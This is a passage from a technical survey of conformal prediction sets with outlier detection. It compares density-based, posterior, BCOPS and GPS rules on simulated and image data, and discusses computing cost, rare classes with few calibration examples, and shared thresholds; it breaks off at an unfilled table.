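Some standard procedures become unreliable when p-values share a calibration set. Fisher's test combines many p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, the test gives false alarms for 20.5 percent of ordinary batches instead of the nominal 5 percent.

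Benchmarks of outlier detectors usually report AUROC, which a finite test set can inflate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) first checked the Beta distribution of false alarm rates on real images. They drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images and measured the false alarm rate of each on the remaining images, which numbered more than 520,000. The rates varied around 10 percent as the theory predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

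They then defined a conformal AUROC. It replaces the measured false alarm rate at every cutoff with an upper bound of the kind that Bates and colleagues derive, and computes the area under the resulting curve. These are some of their results for $\delta=0.01$, in percent, with outliers that resemble the ordinary images:

| Ordinary data | Detector | Usual AUROC | Conformal AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
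| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 86.7 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbours | 80.3 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | Nearest neighbours | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 60.7 |

The correction lowers scores by between one and two points. Novello and colleagues note that new detectors often lead such benchmarks by a fraction of a point. A small lead can still be meaningful, because two detectors tested on the same images share much of the same random variation, and the correction lowers all the scores by similar amounts. But the correction is large enough that a safety argument shouldn't rest on the uncorrected figure.

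AUROC also averages over all cutoffs, including ones with false alarm rates that nobody would accept. For prediction sets, it is more useful to report the detection rate at the chosen $\alpha$ together with the measured share of ordinary inputs that get the empty set.

The conformal correction covers only the false alarm rate. The detection rate needs its own margin of error, like the 76 percent lower bound for the 11 paintings, and that margin applies only to outliers of the kind tested. Testing a thousand more noise images would make the estimate for noise more precise, but it would not show how the method handles another boxing match.

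## Scores that compare a class with other data

The density rule is designed to find the smallest-volume region that holds enough of a class. Such a region can still contain many inputs from other classes, and its volume depends on the coordinates used. Several methods therefore measure the size of a region differently.

### One minimisation, several rules

Let $\mu(x)$ be a non-negative weight that says how costly it is to accept the point $x$. For class $y$, the task is to choose the region $A$ that solves

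$$\min_A\int_A\mu(x)\,dx\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(X\in A\mid Y=y)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

As Guan and Tibshirani show, the solution ranks points by a ratio:

$$A_y=\left\{x:\ \frac{p(x\mid y)}{\mu(x)}\ge t_y\right\},$$

where $t_y$ makes the coverage exactly $1-\alpha$. To see why, take any other region $B$ with at least that coverage. Points in $A_y$ but not in $B$ have $\mu\le p(x\mid y)/t_y$, and points in $B$ but not in $A_y$ have $\mu>p(x\mid y)/t_y$. Therefore

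$$\int_B\mu-\int_{A_y}\mu\ \ge\ \frac{1}{t_y}\Big[P(X\in B\mid Y=y)-P(X\in A_y\mid Y=y)\Big]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. Summing over the $K$ problems shows that the regions together minimise $\int|C(x)|\,\mu(x)\,dx$, the number of labels weighted by $\mu$.

The table shows results for four choices of $\mu$ on the normal classes with means 0 and 4, with $\alpha=0.05$. The test mixture is 45 percent each class and 10 percent outliers from $N(12,1)$.

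| $\mu$ | What the rule minimises | Region of class 2 | First-class inputs that get label 2 | Set at $x=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Volume | $[2.04,\,5.96]$ | 2.1% | empty |
| Training mixture | Average number of labels for training-like inputs | $[2.36,\,\infty)$ | 0.9% | {2} |
| Test mixture | Average number of labels for test inputs | $[2.36,\,8.01]$ | 0.9% | empty |
| Training mixture + 0.01 | A blend of volume and number of labels | $[2.23,\,6.26]$ | 1.3% | empty |

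A constant $\mu$ gives the density rule. If $\mu$ is the training mixture, the ratio is $p(x\mid y)/p(x)=p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, so the rule ranks points for each class by the posterior. BCOPS, the method of Guan and Tibshirani, uses the test mixture. Every label given to an outlier is wrong and makes its set larger, so choosing a rule to keep sets small on test inputs favors leaving the outliers' sets empty.

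In this example, using the test mixture keeps the error as low as the posterior rule does and flags outliers as the density rule does, but only outliers like those in the test data. The first class's region is $(-\infty,\,1.64]$, so an outlier at $-8$ still gets the first label.

In *P-values for classification*, Dümbgen, Igl and Munk (2008) had already derived the rule for the training mixture. They call the p-values of the density rule "typicality indices", after earlier work that used them for normal classes to find inputs from no known class. Because the density rule is a valid test of membership in class $y$, the lemma implies that, at the same coverage, its sets are larger on average for ordinary inputs than those of the posterior rule, unless the two rules accept essentially the same regions. Dümbgen and colleagues accept the larger sets when the aim is to detect inputs from no class.

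With one feature, the density rule gives slightly more labels per ordinary input than the posterior rule, 0.971 against 0.959. The difference grows quickly if the classes also have features that do not distinguish them. If every added feature is standard normal in both classes, the share of second-class inputs that wrongly get the first label under the density rule rises from 2.1 percent with one feature to 21 percent with 10, 71 percent with 100 and 92 percent with 2,048. Under the posterior rule it stays at 0.9 percent, because the added features cancel in the ratio. These figures use the exact densities, so a better density estimate would not lower them.

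The derivation also weakens the objection of Hechtlinger and colleagues that the posterior favours common classes. When each class has its own threshold, the frequency of a class does not affect which points it accepts. As Dümbgen and colleagues point out, only the relative frequencies of the other classes matter, so class frequencies have no effect when there are only two classes.

A ratio of two densities also gives a region that contains the same inputs after a change of coordinates, because the change divides both densities by the same number. When $\mu$ is the training or test mixture, this removes the ambiguity that Le Lan and Dinh found in density scores. The ambiguity returns when $\mu$ contains a constant, as in the last row of the table. Dümbgen and colleagues obtain that rule by adding an imaginary class with constant density and weight $w_0$, here 0.01. The rule approaches the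 posterior rule as $w_0$ approaches zero and the density rule as $w_0$ grows.

### Subtracting the other classes

Hechtlinger and colleagues acknowledge that separate densities discard information about how the classes relate. They suggest a class-interaction score that subtracts the densities of the other classes:

$$s_y(x)=p(x\mid y)-\lambda\sum_{y'\ne y}p(x\mid y').$$

If the threshold $t$ is positive, $s_y(x)\ge t$ holds exactly when $p(x\mid y)$ is at least $t+\lambda\sum_{y'\ne y}p(x\mid y')$. This is the ratio rule with that sum as $\mu$. For equally common classes, it gives the same regions as the imaginary class of Dümbgen and colleagues, with $w_0=t/(K\lambda)$.

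The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal, as the two normal classes show at $\alpha=0.05$:

| $\lambda$ | Region of class 2 | First-class inputs that get label 2 | Set at $x=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $[2.04,\,5.96]$ | 2.1% | empty |
| 1 | $[2.18,\,6.15]$ | 1.5% | empty |
| 4.14 | $[2.36,\,\infty)$ | 0.9% | {2} |
| 5 | below $-3.01$ and above 2.36 | 1.1% | {1, 2} |

At $\lambda=4.14$ the threshold reaches zero and the score reproduces the posterior rule. At $\lambda=5$ the threshold is negative. Far from the data, all densities are nearly zero, so the score is too, and it exceeds both thresholds. Outliers then get both labels, though coverage is still exactly 95 percent. With 1,000 classes the sum has 999 terms, so even a small $\lambda$ might push a threshold below zero. A user should check the sign of every threshold before relying on the alarm.

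Hechtlinger and colleagues illustrate the score only on the iris data, without giving the value of $\lambda$. The boundaries between species look much like those of an ordinary classifier, and the prediction sets remain empty far from the data. But the classes are no longer independent, because adding a species changes every score. All the thresholds then need recalibrating, although the existing densities can be kept.

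### BCOPS

BCOPS stands for balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets. It takes labelled training examples, a batch of unlabelled test inputs and any two-class classifier that outputs a score, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Guan and Tibshirani proceed as follows:

1. Split the labelled examples and the test inputs at random into two halves.
2. For each class $y$, train the classifier on one half to separate the examples of class $y$ from the test inputs.
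3. Apply it to the other half, scoring both the examples of class $y$ and the test inputs.
4. Include label $y$ for a test input unless its score ranks among roughly the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the class's scores.
5. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every test input gets a prediction set.

The classifier makes density estimation unnecessary. Trained on $n$ examples of class $y$ and $m$ test inputs, an ideal classifier outputs

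$$\frac{n\,p(x\mid y)}{n\,p(x\mid y)+m\,p_{\text{test}}(x)},$$

which increases with the ratio $p(x\mid y)/p_{\text{test}}(x)$ and so ranks points correctly. If the ratio depends on only a few features, a classifier can often learn it much more accurately than two separate density estimates would allow.

As with other split thresholds, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ in each class, even if the classifier is poor, as long as each $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. The average set size approaches the minimum only if the estimated ratio also converges to the true one. Guan and Tibshirani note that with many features this usually requires a parametric model, such as a logistic regression in which few features matter.

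They compared three rules on simulated data with ten features. The two known classes differ only in the first feature, and the outliers differ from the first class only in the second, where their mean is 3 instead of 0. There were 1,000 training examples and 1,500 test inputs, a third of them outliers. With $\alpha=0.05$ the results were:

| Rule | Detection rate | Ordinary inputs that get only their true label |
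|---|---|---|
| Density | 46% | 57% |
| Ratio to the training mixture | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

Coverage was between 94 and 97 percent throughout. Even the exact densities would detect only about half of these outliers, so estimation error is not the main reason for the density rule's weak result. A shift of 3 in one feature adds little to the distance from the class centre when nine other features vary too. BCOPS could learn from the test batch that the second feature mattered.

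The posterior rule can detect more outliers than the density rule. In a test on handwritten digits, Guan and Tibshirani used 0 to 5 as known classes and added 6 to 9 to the test data. BCOPS detected the new digits best, followed by the posterior rule and then the density rule. On the known digits, the posterior rule was slightly better than BCOPS, and both were much better than the density rule. The features that separate the known digits evidently also helped to recognise new ones.

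Guan and Tibshirani also use the unlabelled batch to estimate the detection rate, which otherwise requires labelled outliers. For each class, they choose a region where its scores are most concentrated and assume that no outliers fall there. If the region contains 80 percent of one class and none of the others, and 32 percent of the batch falls in it, that class makes up 40 percent of the batch. If the classes overlap, the regions give $K$ equations for the $K$ class frequencies. The rest of the batch must be outliers.

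Suppose 80 percent of 1,000 test inputs appear to be ordinary, 3 percent of ordinary inputs trigger false alarms, and 180 inputs get the empty set. Then 24 of the 180 alarms are false, and the other 156 are correct, so the detector finds 78 percent of the 200 outliers. If only 75 percent of the inputs were really ordinary, the detection rate would be 63 percent. Mistaking outliers for ordinary inputs therefore makes the estimated detection rate too high.

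On a network intrusion dataset with 116 features, the estimated detection rate reached 95 percent at $\alpha=0.0005$. Only 3.5 percent of the roughly 180,000 test connections were outliers, but that was still more than 6,000.

Splitting a small sample leaves few examples in each part. *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* avoids splitting by growing many trees on random resamples. To compare a test input with a training example, it uses only the trees whose resamples contain neither. Its $\mu$ is the test density plus a multiple of the training density, so the user can give more weight to ordinary inputs. The guaranteed coverage falls to $1-2\alpha$, or 90 percent at $\alpha=0.05$, although measured coverage is usually close to $1-\alpha$ or above it.

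### GPS

Wang and Qiao (2022), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, address the same minimisation without estimating a ratio. They object to BCOPS because a score estimated from a finite sample may not give small sets, even if the true ratio would. Their method, the generalized prediction set (GPS), therefore learns the boundary of each region directly. They published the final version of the paper as *Set-valued Classification with Out-of-distribution Detection for Many Classes* (2023).

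For class $y$, it looks for a function $f$ that is positive on the class and negative on as many test inputs as possible. The region is $\{x:f(x)\ge0\}$. Counting the accepted test inputs exactly would make the optimisation very hard, so GPS replaces the count with the hinge loss, which increases in a straight line once a point comes too close to the wrong side:

$$\min_f\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[1+f(x_j)\big]_+ + c\,J(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1{n_y}\sum_{i=1}^{n_y}\big[1-f(x_i)\big]_+\le\alpha .$$

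Here $[u]_+$ is the larger of $u$ and 0, the first sum runs over the test inputs and the second over the examples of class $y$. The penalty $J$, with weight $c$, keeps the function simple and pushes the region to be small. The solution has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\kappa(x,x_i)-\sum_j b_j\,\kappa(x,x_j)-\rho,$$

with non-negative weights $a_i$ and $b_j$ and a bump function $\kappa$. It resembles the class-interaction score: bumps on the class's own examples raise the score and bumps on test inputs lower it. GPS learns the weight of each bump, whereas Hechtlinger and colleagues use one $\lambda$ for all.

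A second version, GPSKFS, also learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In both versions, Wang and Qiao then reset the threshold using held-out examples of the class. Both versions rely on the same assumption as BCOPS and produce the same kind of prediction set.

Their theory bounds the excess hinge loss on test inputs, measured against the best function of limited complexity, by a term of order $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt{n_y}$. This rate does not depend on the number of features, so it looks much better than the rates for density estimation. However, the best function of limited complexity may itself be far from the best region.

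### The comparison on digits and speech

Wang and Qiao tested six methods on two real datasets with 256 features each, repeating every test 200 times with $\alpha=0.01$. In Zipcode, a collection of handwritten digits, the known classes were 0, 6, 8 and 9, and the other six digits were outliers. In Phoneme, a collection of speech sounds, four sounds were known and "sh" was the outlier. Each known class had about 500 training examples.

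The one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around a single class without other data. BSVM is a two-class SVM that also trains on the test inputs.

| Method | Trains on test inputs | Zipcode: detection rate | Zipcode: labels per ordinary input | Phoneme: detection rate | Phoneme: labels per ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | no | 3.2% | 2.69 | 25.1% | 2.33 |
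| One-class SVM | no | 8.2% | 2.42 | 53.0% | 1.97 |
| BCOPS | yes | 46.9% | 1.47 | 68.4% | 1.84 |
| BSVM | yes | 62.8% | 1.37 | 88.1% | 1.60 |
| GPS | yes | 64.7% | 1.26 | 98.2% | 1.46 |
| GPSKFS | yes | 71.7% | 1.15 | 95.8% | 1.41 |

The density rule's regions were far too large, so it gave ordinary digits an average of 2.69 of the four possible labels and gave almost every outlier at least one.

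The comparison strongly favours the methods that train on test inputs, because their training data included outliers from the same classes they had to detect. Wang and Qiao held out the test inputs used to measure performance, but drew them from those same classes. The test data also contained more outliers than most applications would supply. On Zipcode, GPS gave 1.26 labels per ordinary input but only 0.62 per input overall. Since 35 percent of the outliers got at least one label, outliers must have made up at least 70 percent of the test images. The same calculation for Phoneme gives more than a third.

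The one-class SVM, which does not train on test inputs, helps separate the benefit of those inputs from that of a better score. Replacing the kernel density with this SVM raised detection by 5 percentage points on Zipcode and 28 on Phoneme. Switching from it to BSVM, which does train on test inputs, added another 55 and 35 points. The test inputs probably account for most of the gain on Zipcode, while on Phoneme the choice of score mattered nearly as much. This division is rough because the two SVMs differ in more than their data.

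All six methods received the same 256 raw features, but these suit the density rule especially badly. Wang and Qiao chose its bandwidth from a range based on a rule of thumb. With 256 features and a few hundred examples, the rule of thumb makes each bump about as wide as the typical spread of a feature. Hechtlinger and colleagues used features from a trained network, so the 3.2 percent is weak evidence of how their ImageNet classifier would perform.

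Coverage also differed slightly between the methods. On Zipcode, class coverage was 98.7 to 99.4 percent for the density rule, 98.1 to 99.1 percent for GPS and 97.0 to 98.6 percent for GPSKFS. Wang and Qiao used the same held-out data to choose the settings and to set the thresholds, which breaks the independence that the exact guarantee needs. Regions with lower coverage are smaller and exclude more outliers, but a difference of one or two points cannot explain a gap of 60 points.

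Their two simulations give a less one-sided picture:

| Method | Simulation 1: detection rate | Simulation 1: labels per ordinary input | Simulation 2: detection rate | Simulation 2: labels per ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 97.7% | 1.62 | 33.3% | 2.65 |
| One-class SVM | 99.9% | 1.56 | 98.8% | 2.27 |
| BCOPS | 76.7% | 1.34 | 26.4% | 2.48 |
| BSVM | 93.9% | 1.33 | 83.2% | 2.27 |
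| GPS | 99.8% | 1.29 | 97.6% | 2.18 |
| GPSKFS | 99.2% | 1.28 | 100% | 1.32 |

The first has four normal classes in two features, plus eight features of weak noise, with $\alpha=0.05$. The density rule detected 21 percentage points more outliers than BCOPS, although its sets were larger. The second has three ring-shaped classes, outliers in a wider ring and 98 features of pure noise, with $\alpha=0.01$. BCOPS detected even fewer outliers than the density rule, even though it used test data containing them, while the one-class SVM detected nearly all of them without test data. Only GPSKFS, which can discard the noise features, also gave small sets.

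Access to test data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good detection. The density rule is weakest when many features carry no information about the class. On real data, the methods that compared classes with test inputs did much better.

### Without a suitable test batch

BCOPS and GPS need a batch of test inputs before they can make a prediction. No such batch exists when a scanner is used on its first patient, or when a developer has to set the thresholds before release. The density rule, the one-class SVM and MMDCP can still be used in these cases because they are trained only on labelled examples.

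A batch without outliers gives no protection against later ones, because the test mixture then contains only the known classes and the ideal rule becomes a posterior rule with the class frequencies of the test data. Rare outliers have little effect on the ideal rule but make it hard to learn. In the example with normal classes, reducing the outliers from 10 percent of the test mixture to 0.1 percent moves the right edge of the second class's region only from 8.01 to 8.60. But a batch of 1,000 inputs would then contain one outlier on average, which is too few for any classifier to learn the edge.

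The outliers can also change after training. If a user keeps the old classifiers and thresholds, coverage of the known classes does not fall, but the rule may accept new kinds of outlier, like the one at $-8$. Training again on a new batch solves this but requires new classifiers for all $K$ classes.

As future work, Wang and Qiao suggest a version without test data that would use the other known classes to help refine each region. Artificial or collected outliers could also replace the test batch, but Wang and Qiao warn that the sets might then no longer be as small as possible on real inputs.

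Two later methods by Wang and Qiao use neural networks. *Deep Generalized Prediction Set Classifier and Its Theoretical Guarantees* extends GPS to large datasets, and *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback* (2026, first published in 2025) adapts it to inputs that arrive one after another. The second method, BanditGPS, gives each input a prediction set, then predicts a single label or "outlier" and receives feedback only on whether that prediction was right.

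A wrong guess does not reveal the true label, so BanditGPS weights each correct guess by the inverse of the probability of choosing that label. If that probability was 0.25, the input counts four times, which makes up on average for the inputs of that class it guessed wrongly. The network's loss penalises the number of labels in the prediction set, any set that is not empty, and each class whose coverage is too low. The weight on a class's coverage penalty rises while its coverage is too low and falls when its coverage is higher than required. The first two penalties discourage accepting any input that arrives, so the stream takes the place of the test batch.

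Wang and Qiao tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with some classes held back as outliers. The lowest coverage among the known classes approached the 95 percent target as training went on. It detected outliers better and gave smaller prediction sets than an earlier online method, which they adapted so that it could return empty sets. Putting more weight on detection made the sets larger.

The coverage guarantee is much weaker than with a calibration set. It concerns the average over all $T$ steps, so early coverage can be poor, and it assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which excludes the changing outliers that motivate an online method. The guaranteed average is

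$$1-\alpha-\frac{M}{T\,\eta\,p(y)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size for adjusting the class weights and $M$ is an upper limit on those weights, which Wang and Qiao assume exists. In their experiments the weights stayed below 6. With $M=6$, a class that makes up 10 percent of inputs, and $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, the guarantee after 6,000 steps is only about 18 percent. Coming within 5 percentage points of the target would take 1.44 million steps.

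## What many classes cost

Wang and Qiao mention many classes in the title of their paper on GPS, but their tests had only three or four. ImageNet has 1,000, and catalogues of species have several thousand.

### Computing and storage

A kernel estimate compares each new input with every stored example. For ImageNet, the stored examples are 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, which fill about 10 GB at four bytes per number. If the program has stored the length of each vector, a squared distance takes 2,048 multiplications, so comparing one new image with all the stored examples takes about 2.5 billion. An ordinary classifier ends in a linear layer, which multiplies the features by one vector of weights per class. This takes 2 million multiplications and 8 MB. The kernel estimate needs about 1,200 times as much computation and memory because it stores a vector for each of the 1,200 images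 in a class, while the linear layer stores one vector per class.

Hechtlinger and colleagues concede that their method is "relatively slow" in use and hope for approximations that preserve the ranking of points and run on graphics processors. Despite the factor of 1,200, the densities add only about 30 percent to the arithmetic, because Xception already performs about 8.4 billion multiplications per image. Memory is the bigger problem, because the densities need much more of it than Xception's weights, which take up only about 90 MB. Splitting the data halves both the added arithmetic and the added memory, because the method keeps only one threshold per class from the calibration images.

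Gaussian estimates can be far cheaper, depending on the covariance matrix. These are the costs for 1,000 classes with 1,200 images each and 2,048 features:

| Score | Memory | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel estimate or exact neighbour search | 9.8 GB | 2.5 billion |
| Gaussian, separate covariance for each class | 8.4 GB | 2.1 billion |
| Gaussian, variances only | 16 MB | 4.1 million |
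| Gaussian, one shared covariance | 17 MB | 4.1 million |
| Linear layer, for comparison | 8 MB | 2.0 million |

Storing a separate covariance matrix for each class takes almost as much memory as storing the class's feature vectors, because the matrix has nearly as many distinct entries as the vectors do. With a shared covariance, the program transforms the input once and then compares it with 1,000 class means, which takes about twice as much computation as the linear layer. Keeping only the variances, as Lin and colleagues do in MMDCP, takes about the same amount of computation and lets each class have its own spread, but it ignores correlations between features.

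Approximate neighbour search keeps the flexible density and avoids most of the comparisons. A typical index sorts the stored vectors into cells and searches only the cells closest to the new input. If there are 1,000 cells and the program searches the nearest ten, it compares the input with 1,000 cell centres and about 12,000 vectors, roughly 1 percent of the original number of comparisons. Memory use stays the same unless the index also compresses the vectors.

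The class-by-class rule can use such an index even though the nearest vectors overall may come from only a few of the 1,000 classes, because it doesn't need a distance for every class. If the rule accepts an input for class $y$ when the input's $k$-th nearest neighbour in that class lies within $r_y$, the program only has to find the stored examples within the largest $r_y$ and count how many of each class fall within that class's own radius. It rejects the input for any class with fewer than $k$.

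An approximate search sometimes misses a neighbour and so overstates the distance. Coverage is still exact if the calibration examples go through the same search, because the approximate distance is then just another fixed score. The ranking may become less accurate, which may make the prediction sets larger.

Setting the thresholds takes little computation. Comparing 600 calibration images with 600 stored images of the same class takes about 740 million multiplications, and doing this for all 1,000 classes takes about as much computation as running Xception on 90 images. Extracting the features of 1.2 million images takes far longer.

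### Does BCOPS grow quadratically?

Lin and colleagues say that the cost of BCOPS grows with the square of the number of classes. They cite two papers for this but do not derive it. The algorithm of Guan and Tibshirani trains two classifiers per class, one on each half of the data, to separate the examples of that class from the unlabelled test inputs. With $N$ training examples in total and a batch of $B$ test inputs, the $2K$ training runs together process

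$$\sum_{y=1}^{K}(n_y+B)=N+KB$$

examples. For a fixed batch and a fixed number of examples per class, this grows in proportion to $K$. It becomes quadratic if the batch grows in proportion to $K$ too, which is reasonable for a user who wants the batch to contain enough inputs of each class. With 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images, the runs process 51 million examples. Doubling the number of classes raises this to 102 million if the batch stays the same, and to 202 million if the batch doubles.

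The claim therefore holds for only one of the two ways of scaling up, and it assumes that the classifier's training time is proportional to the number of examples. Lin and colleagues' run times don't show quadratic growth. Their simulations with one class and with four used the same numbers of features, examples per class and test inputs. Going from one class to four made BCOPS with logistic regression take 6.5 times as long and MMDCP 5.7 times as long, whereas quadratic growth would give a factor of 16. With four classes, BCOPS with random forests took almost five times as long as MMDCP because forests are slow to train.

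Guan and Tibshirani also describe a version that doesn't split the data and trains a new classifier for every pair of class and test input. They avoid it because of its "huge computational cost". In the ImageNet example, it would need 50 million classifiers.

GPS also solves one problem per class, each involving that class and the test inputs. Wang and Qiao point out that a user can solve these problems in parallel. This shortens the wait if enough machines are available, but the total work stays the same.

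### Adding and removing classes

Despite these drawbacks, the density rule makes it easy to change the list of classes. To add a class, a user extracts the features of its examples, fits a density to some of them and sets a threshold on the rest. To remove one, the user deletes its vectors and threshold. Neither step changes the acceptance regions of the other classes, so their coverage stays the same. In a posterior-based classifier, by contrast, a new class adds a term to the denominator of every posterior, so all the thresholds need recalibrating even if the old part of the network stays the same.

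Xception was not trained on the added classes' images, so splitting them gives the exact guarantee. This is one advantage over the original classes, because splitting ImageNet's training images does not give it.

A shared covariance matrix makes the classes slightly less independent of each other. Re-estimating it to include a new class would change every distance, so every class would need a new threshold. Keeping the old matrix and adding only the new class's mean avoids this, and coverage of the new class still holds because its own calibration examples set its threshold.

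A new class can add its label to a prediction set but cannot remove an old label, so some inputs that used to get the empty set may no longer get it. The false alarm rate and the detection rate can therefore only fall or stay the same.

### Classes with too few calibration examples

Under the exact rule, a class needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ calibration examples before it can reject any input, or 9 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 19 at $\alpha=0.05$. If even one class has fewer, the alarm can never go off.

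Such small classes are typical of collections with many rare classes. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, report that the median class has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018, which covers species of all kinds. With class-by-class thresholds at $\alpha=0.1$, every prediction set would contain at least half the species in the collection.

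Even when classes are equally common, random sampling can leave some with too few calibration examples. In their 2023 study of class-by-class thresholds, Ding and colleagues drew calibration images at random from ImageNet. With an average of ten images per class, the sets at $\alpha=0.1$ contained 354 labels on average. Under a Poisson approximation, about a third of the classes would have received eight images or fewer, which puts about 333 labels into every set and accounts for most of the 354. At $\alpha=0.05$, a random sample from 1,000 equally common classes must average about 41 examples per class for a 95 percent chance that every class gets at least 19. Drawing 19 from each class takes less than half as many examples.

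The obvious way to restore the alarm is never to predict the rare classes, which Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest as a way to preserve marginal coverage if a user does it "carefully". They leave the details to future work, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the omitted classes make up a share $m$ of all inputs. Their coverage is zero, so the other classes need coverage of at least

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-m}$$

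to keep marginal coverage at $1-\alpha$. Their permitted miss rate drops to $(\alpha-m)/(1-m)$, and the minimum number of calibration examples rises to $(1-\alpha)/(\alpha-m)$, rounded up. For $\alpha=0.05$ this gives:

| Share of inputs in omitted classes | Coverage the others need | Minimum calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 19 |
| 1% | 96.0% | 24 |
| 2% | 96.9% | 32 |
| 3% | 97.9% | 48 |
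| 4% | 99.0% | 95 |
| 5% | 100% | no number is enough |

Omitting some classes can therefore force the omission of others. A class with 30 calibration examples is large enough when the omitted classes make up 1 percent of inputs, but too small when they make up 2 percent. Omitting that class as well raises the minimum number of calibration examples again for the rest. The remaining regions also grow and include more outliers. For a standard normal class, omitting classes that make up 4 percent of inputs widens the region from 1.96 to 2.56 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

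Members of the omitted classes get either the empty set or only wrong labels. Ding and colleagues illustrate why this can be unacceptable with a diagnostic system that may have excellent marginal coverage even though its prediction sets contain only common, fairly harmless conditions and never a brain haemorrhage. The user also has to know $m$, and the frequencies of rare classes are hard to estimate accurately.

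A less drastic alternative is to give each small class the lowest miss rate its data allow. A class with five calibration examples can use its lowest score as the threshold, which gives average coverage of 5/6, or 83 percent. If such classes make up 3 percent of inputs, their misses account for 0.5 of the 5 percentage points allowed, and the other classes each need 95.4 percent coverage and at least 21 examples. Omitting the small classes would raise those requirements to 97.9 percent and 48 examples. However, a threshold based on five examples is very unstable, and about one such class in six would have coverage below 70 percent.

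For a kernel estimate, the lowered threshold of Lei and colleagues also helps, because it doesn't require splitting the data, so all the examples of a class count towards the minimum class size. A class of 19 examples is then large enough at $\alpha=0.05$, though a density estimated from 19 points in 2,048 dimensions will rank new inputs poorly.

### Set size and detection as classes are added

Suppose each acceptance region accepts an outlier with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The outlier then avoids all $K$ regions with probability $0.999^K$:

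| Classes | Probability of the empty set | Average labels per outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 10 |

With 1,000 classes, keeping the detection rate at 90 percent would require each region to accept an outlier with probability of only about 0.0001.

Real regions are not independent, and the detection rate depends on how they overlap. If 1,000 regions each accepted an outlier with probability 0.001 and no two overlapped, together they would accept every outlier. If the regions instead formed 100 independent groups of ten, and the regions in each group always accepted the same inputs, the detection rate would be 90.5 percent, as with 100 independent regions.

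The ImageNet results suggest that overlap helps considerably. At $\alpha=0.5$, where half the validation images got their true label and a quarter got the empty set, Hechtlinger and colleagues report an average of 2.7 labels per image. If the average counts empty sets as zero, each image received about 2.2 wrong labels on average, so the average probability that a given wrong class accepted an image was 0.0022. If wrong classes accepted images independently, only 11 percent of the images that missed their true label would have received no labels. About half of them received none, so labels cluster on some images and leave others empty.

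The clustering may also explain why the thresholds needed 2.7 labels for 50 percent coverage, when choosing the class with the highest density was right for 72.1 percent of images. An image with high densities for many classes passes many thresholds at once, but this doesn't affect which density is highest. If this explanation is right, much of the excess set size comes from differences between images that have little to do with their class.

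Two of the paper's examples show the trade-off for single images. For a photograph of a barber shop, the set at $\alpha=0.6$ contained the right label and several related ones, such as "Bakery". At $\alpha=0.8$ it contained only the right label. For a photograph of a brain coral, the set at $\alpha=0.6$ included some clearly wrong classes. At 0.8 it contained "Brain Coral" and "Coral Reef", at 0.9 only "Coral Reef", and at 0.95 nothing. Raising $\alpha$ removed the true label before a wrong one because the photograph ranked higher among coral reefs than among brain corals.

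Posterior scores need far fewer labels than density scores for ordinary images. Ding and colleagues reached 90 percent marginal coverage on ImageNet with an average of 1.9 labels, using a single threshold on the posterior. With a threshold for each class and an average of 75 calibration images per class, they needed 4.2 labels for 90 percent coverage, whereas Hechtlinger and colleagues needed 2.7 for 50 percent. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the networks are unlikely to account for most of that gap.

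A user who cares mainly about the alarm can recover some detection power. With many classes, ordinary inputs also have more regions to fall in, so the false alarm rate can be well below $\alpha$, as it was on ImageNet. The user could compute the largest p-value over the classes for each input in another held-out set of ordinary inputs, then set the alarm's cutoff at the 5th percentile of these values. That gives a false alarm rate of 5 percent and usually a higher detection rate than a cutoff of $\alpha=0.05$. If the same cutoff also decides which labels enter the set, coverage falls below 95 percent.

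### Sharing thresholds between classes

The remedies for small classes mostly share calibration data. Ding and colleagues group classes whose scores have similar distributions and compute one threshold per group. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the calibration data into one part for grouping and one for thresholds.
2. Describe each class by several quantiles of its scores in the first part.
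3. Group classes with similar quantiles by $k$-means, a standard clustering algorithm, giving more weight to classes with more examples.
4. Pool the second part within each group and take one threshold from the pooled scores.

Classes with too few examples to group go into a "null" cluster, which uses a single threshold computed from all classes together. The prediction set can then exclude even the rarest class, so it can be empty again.

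Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for each group as a whole. For a single class, it can fall below $1-\alpha$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the group. This single-class guarantee does not apply to the null cluster.

They tested this on four image collections with 100 to 1,000 classes. The table shows results for the posterior score at a coverage target of 90 percent. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90 percent, in percentage points, and the number after the slash is the average set size.

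| Data | Calibration images per class | One threshold | One per class | One per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
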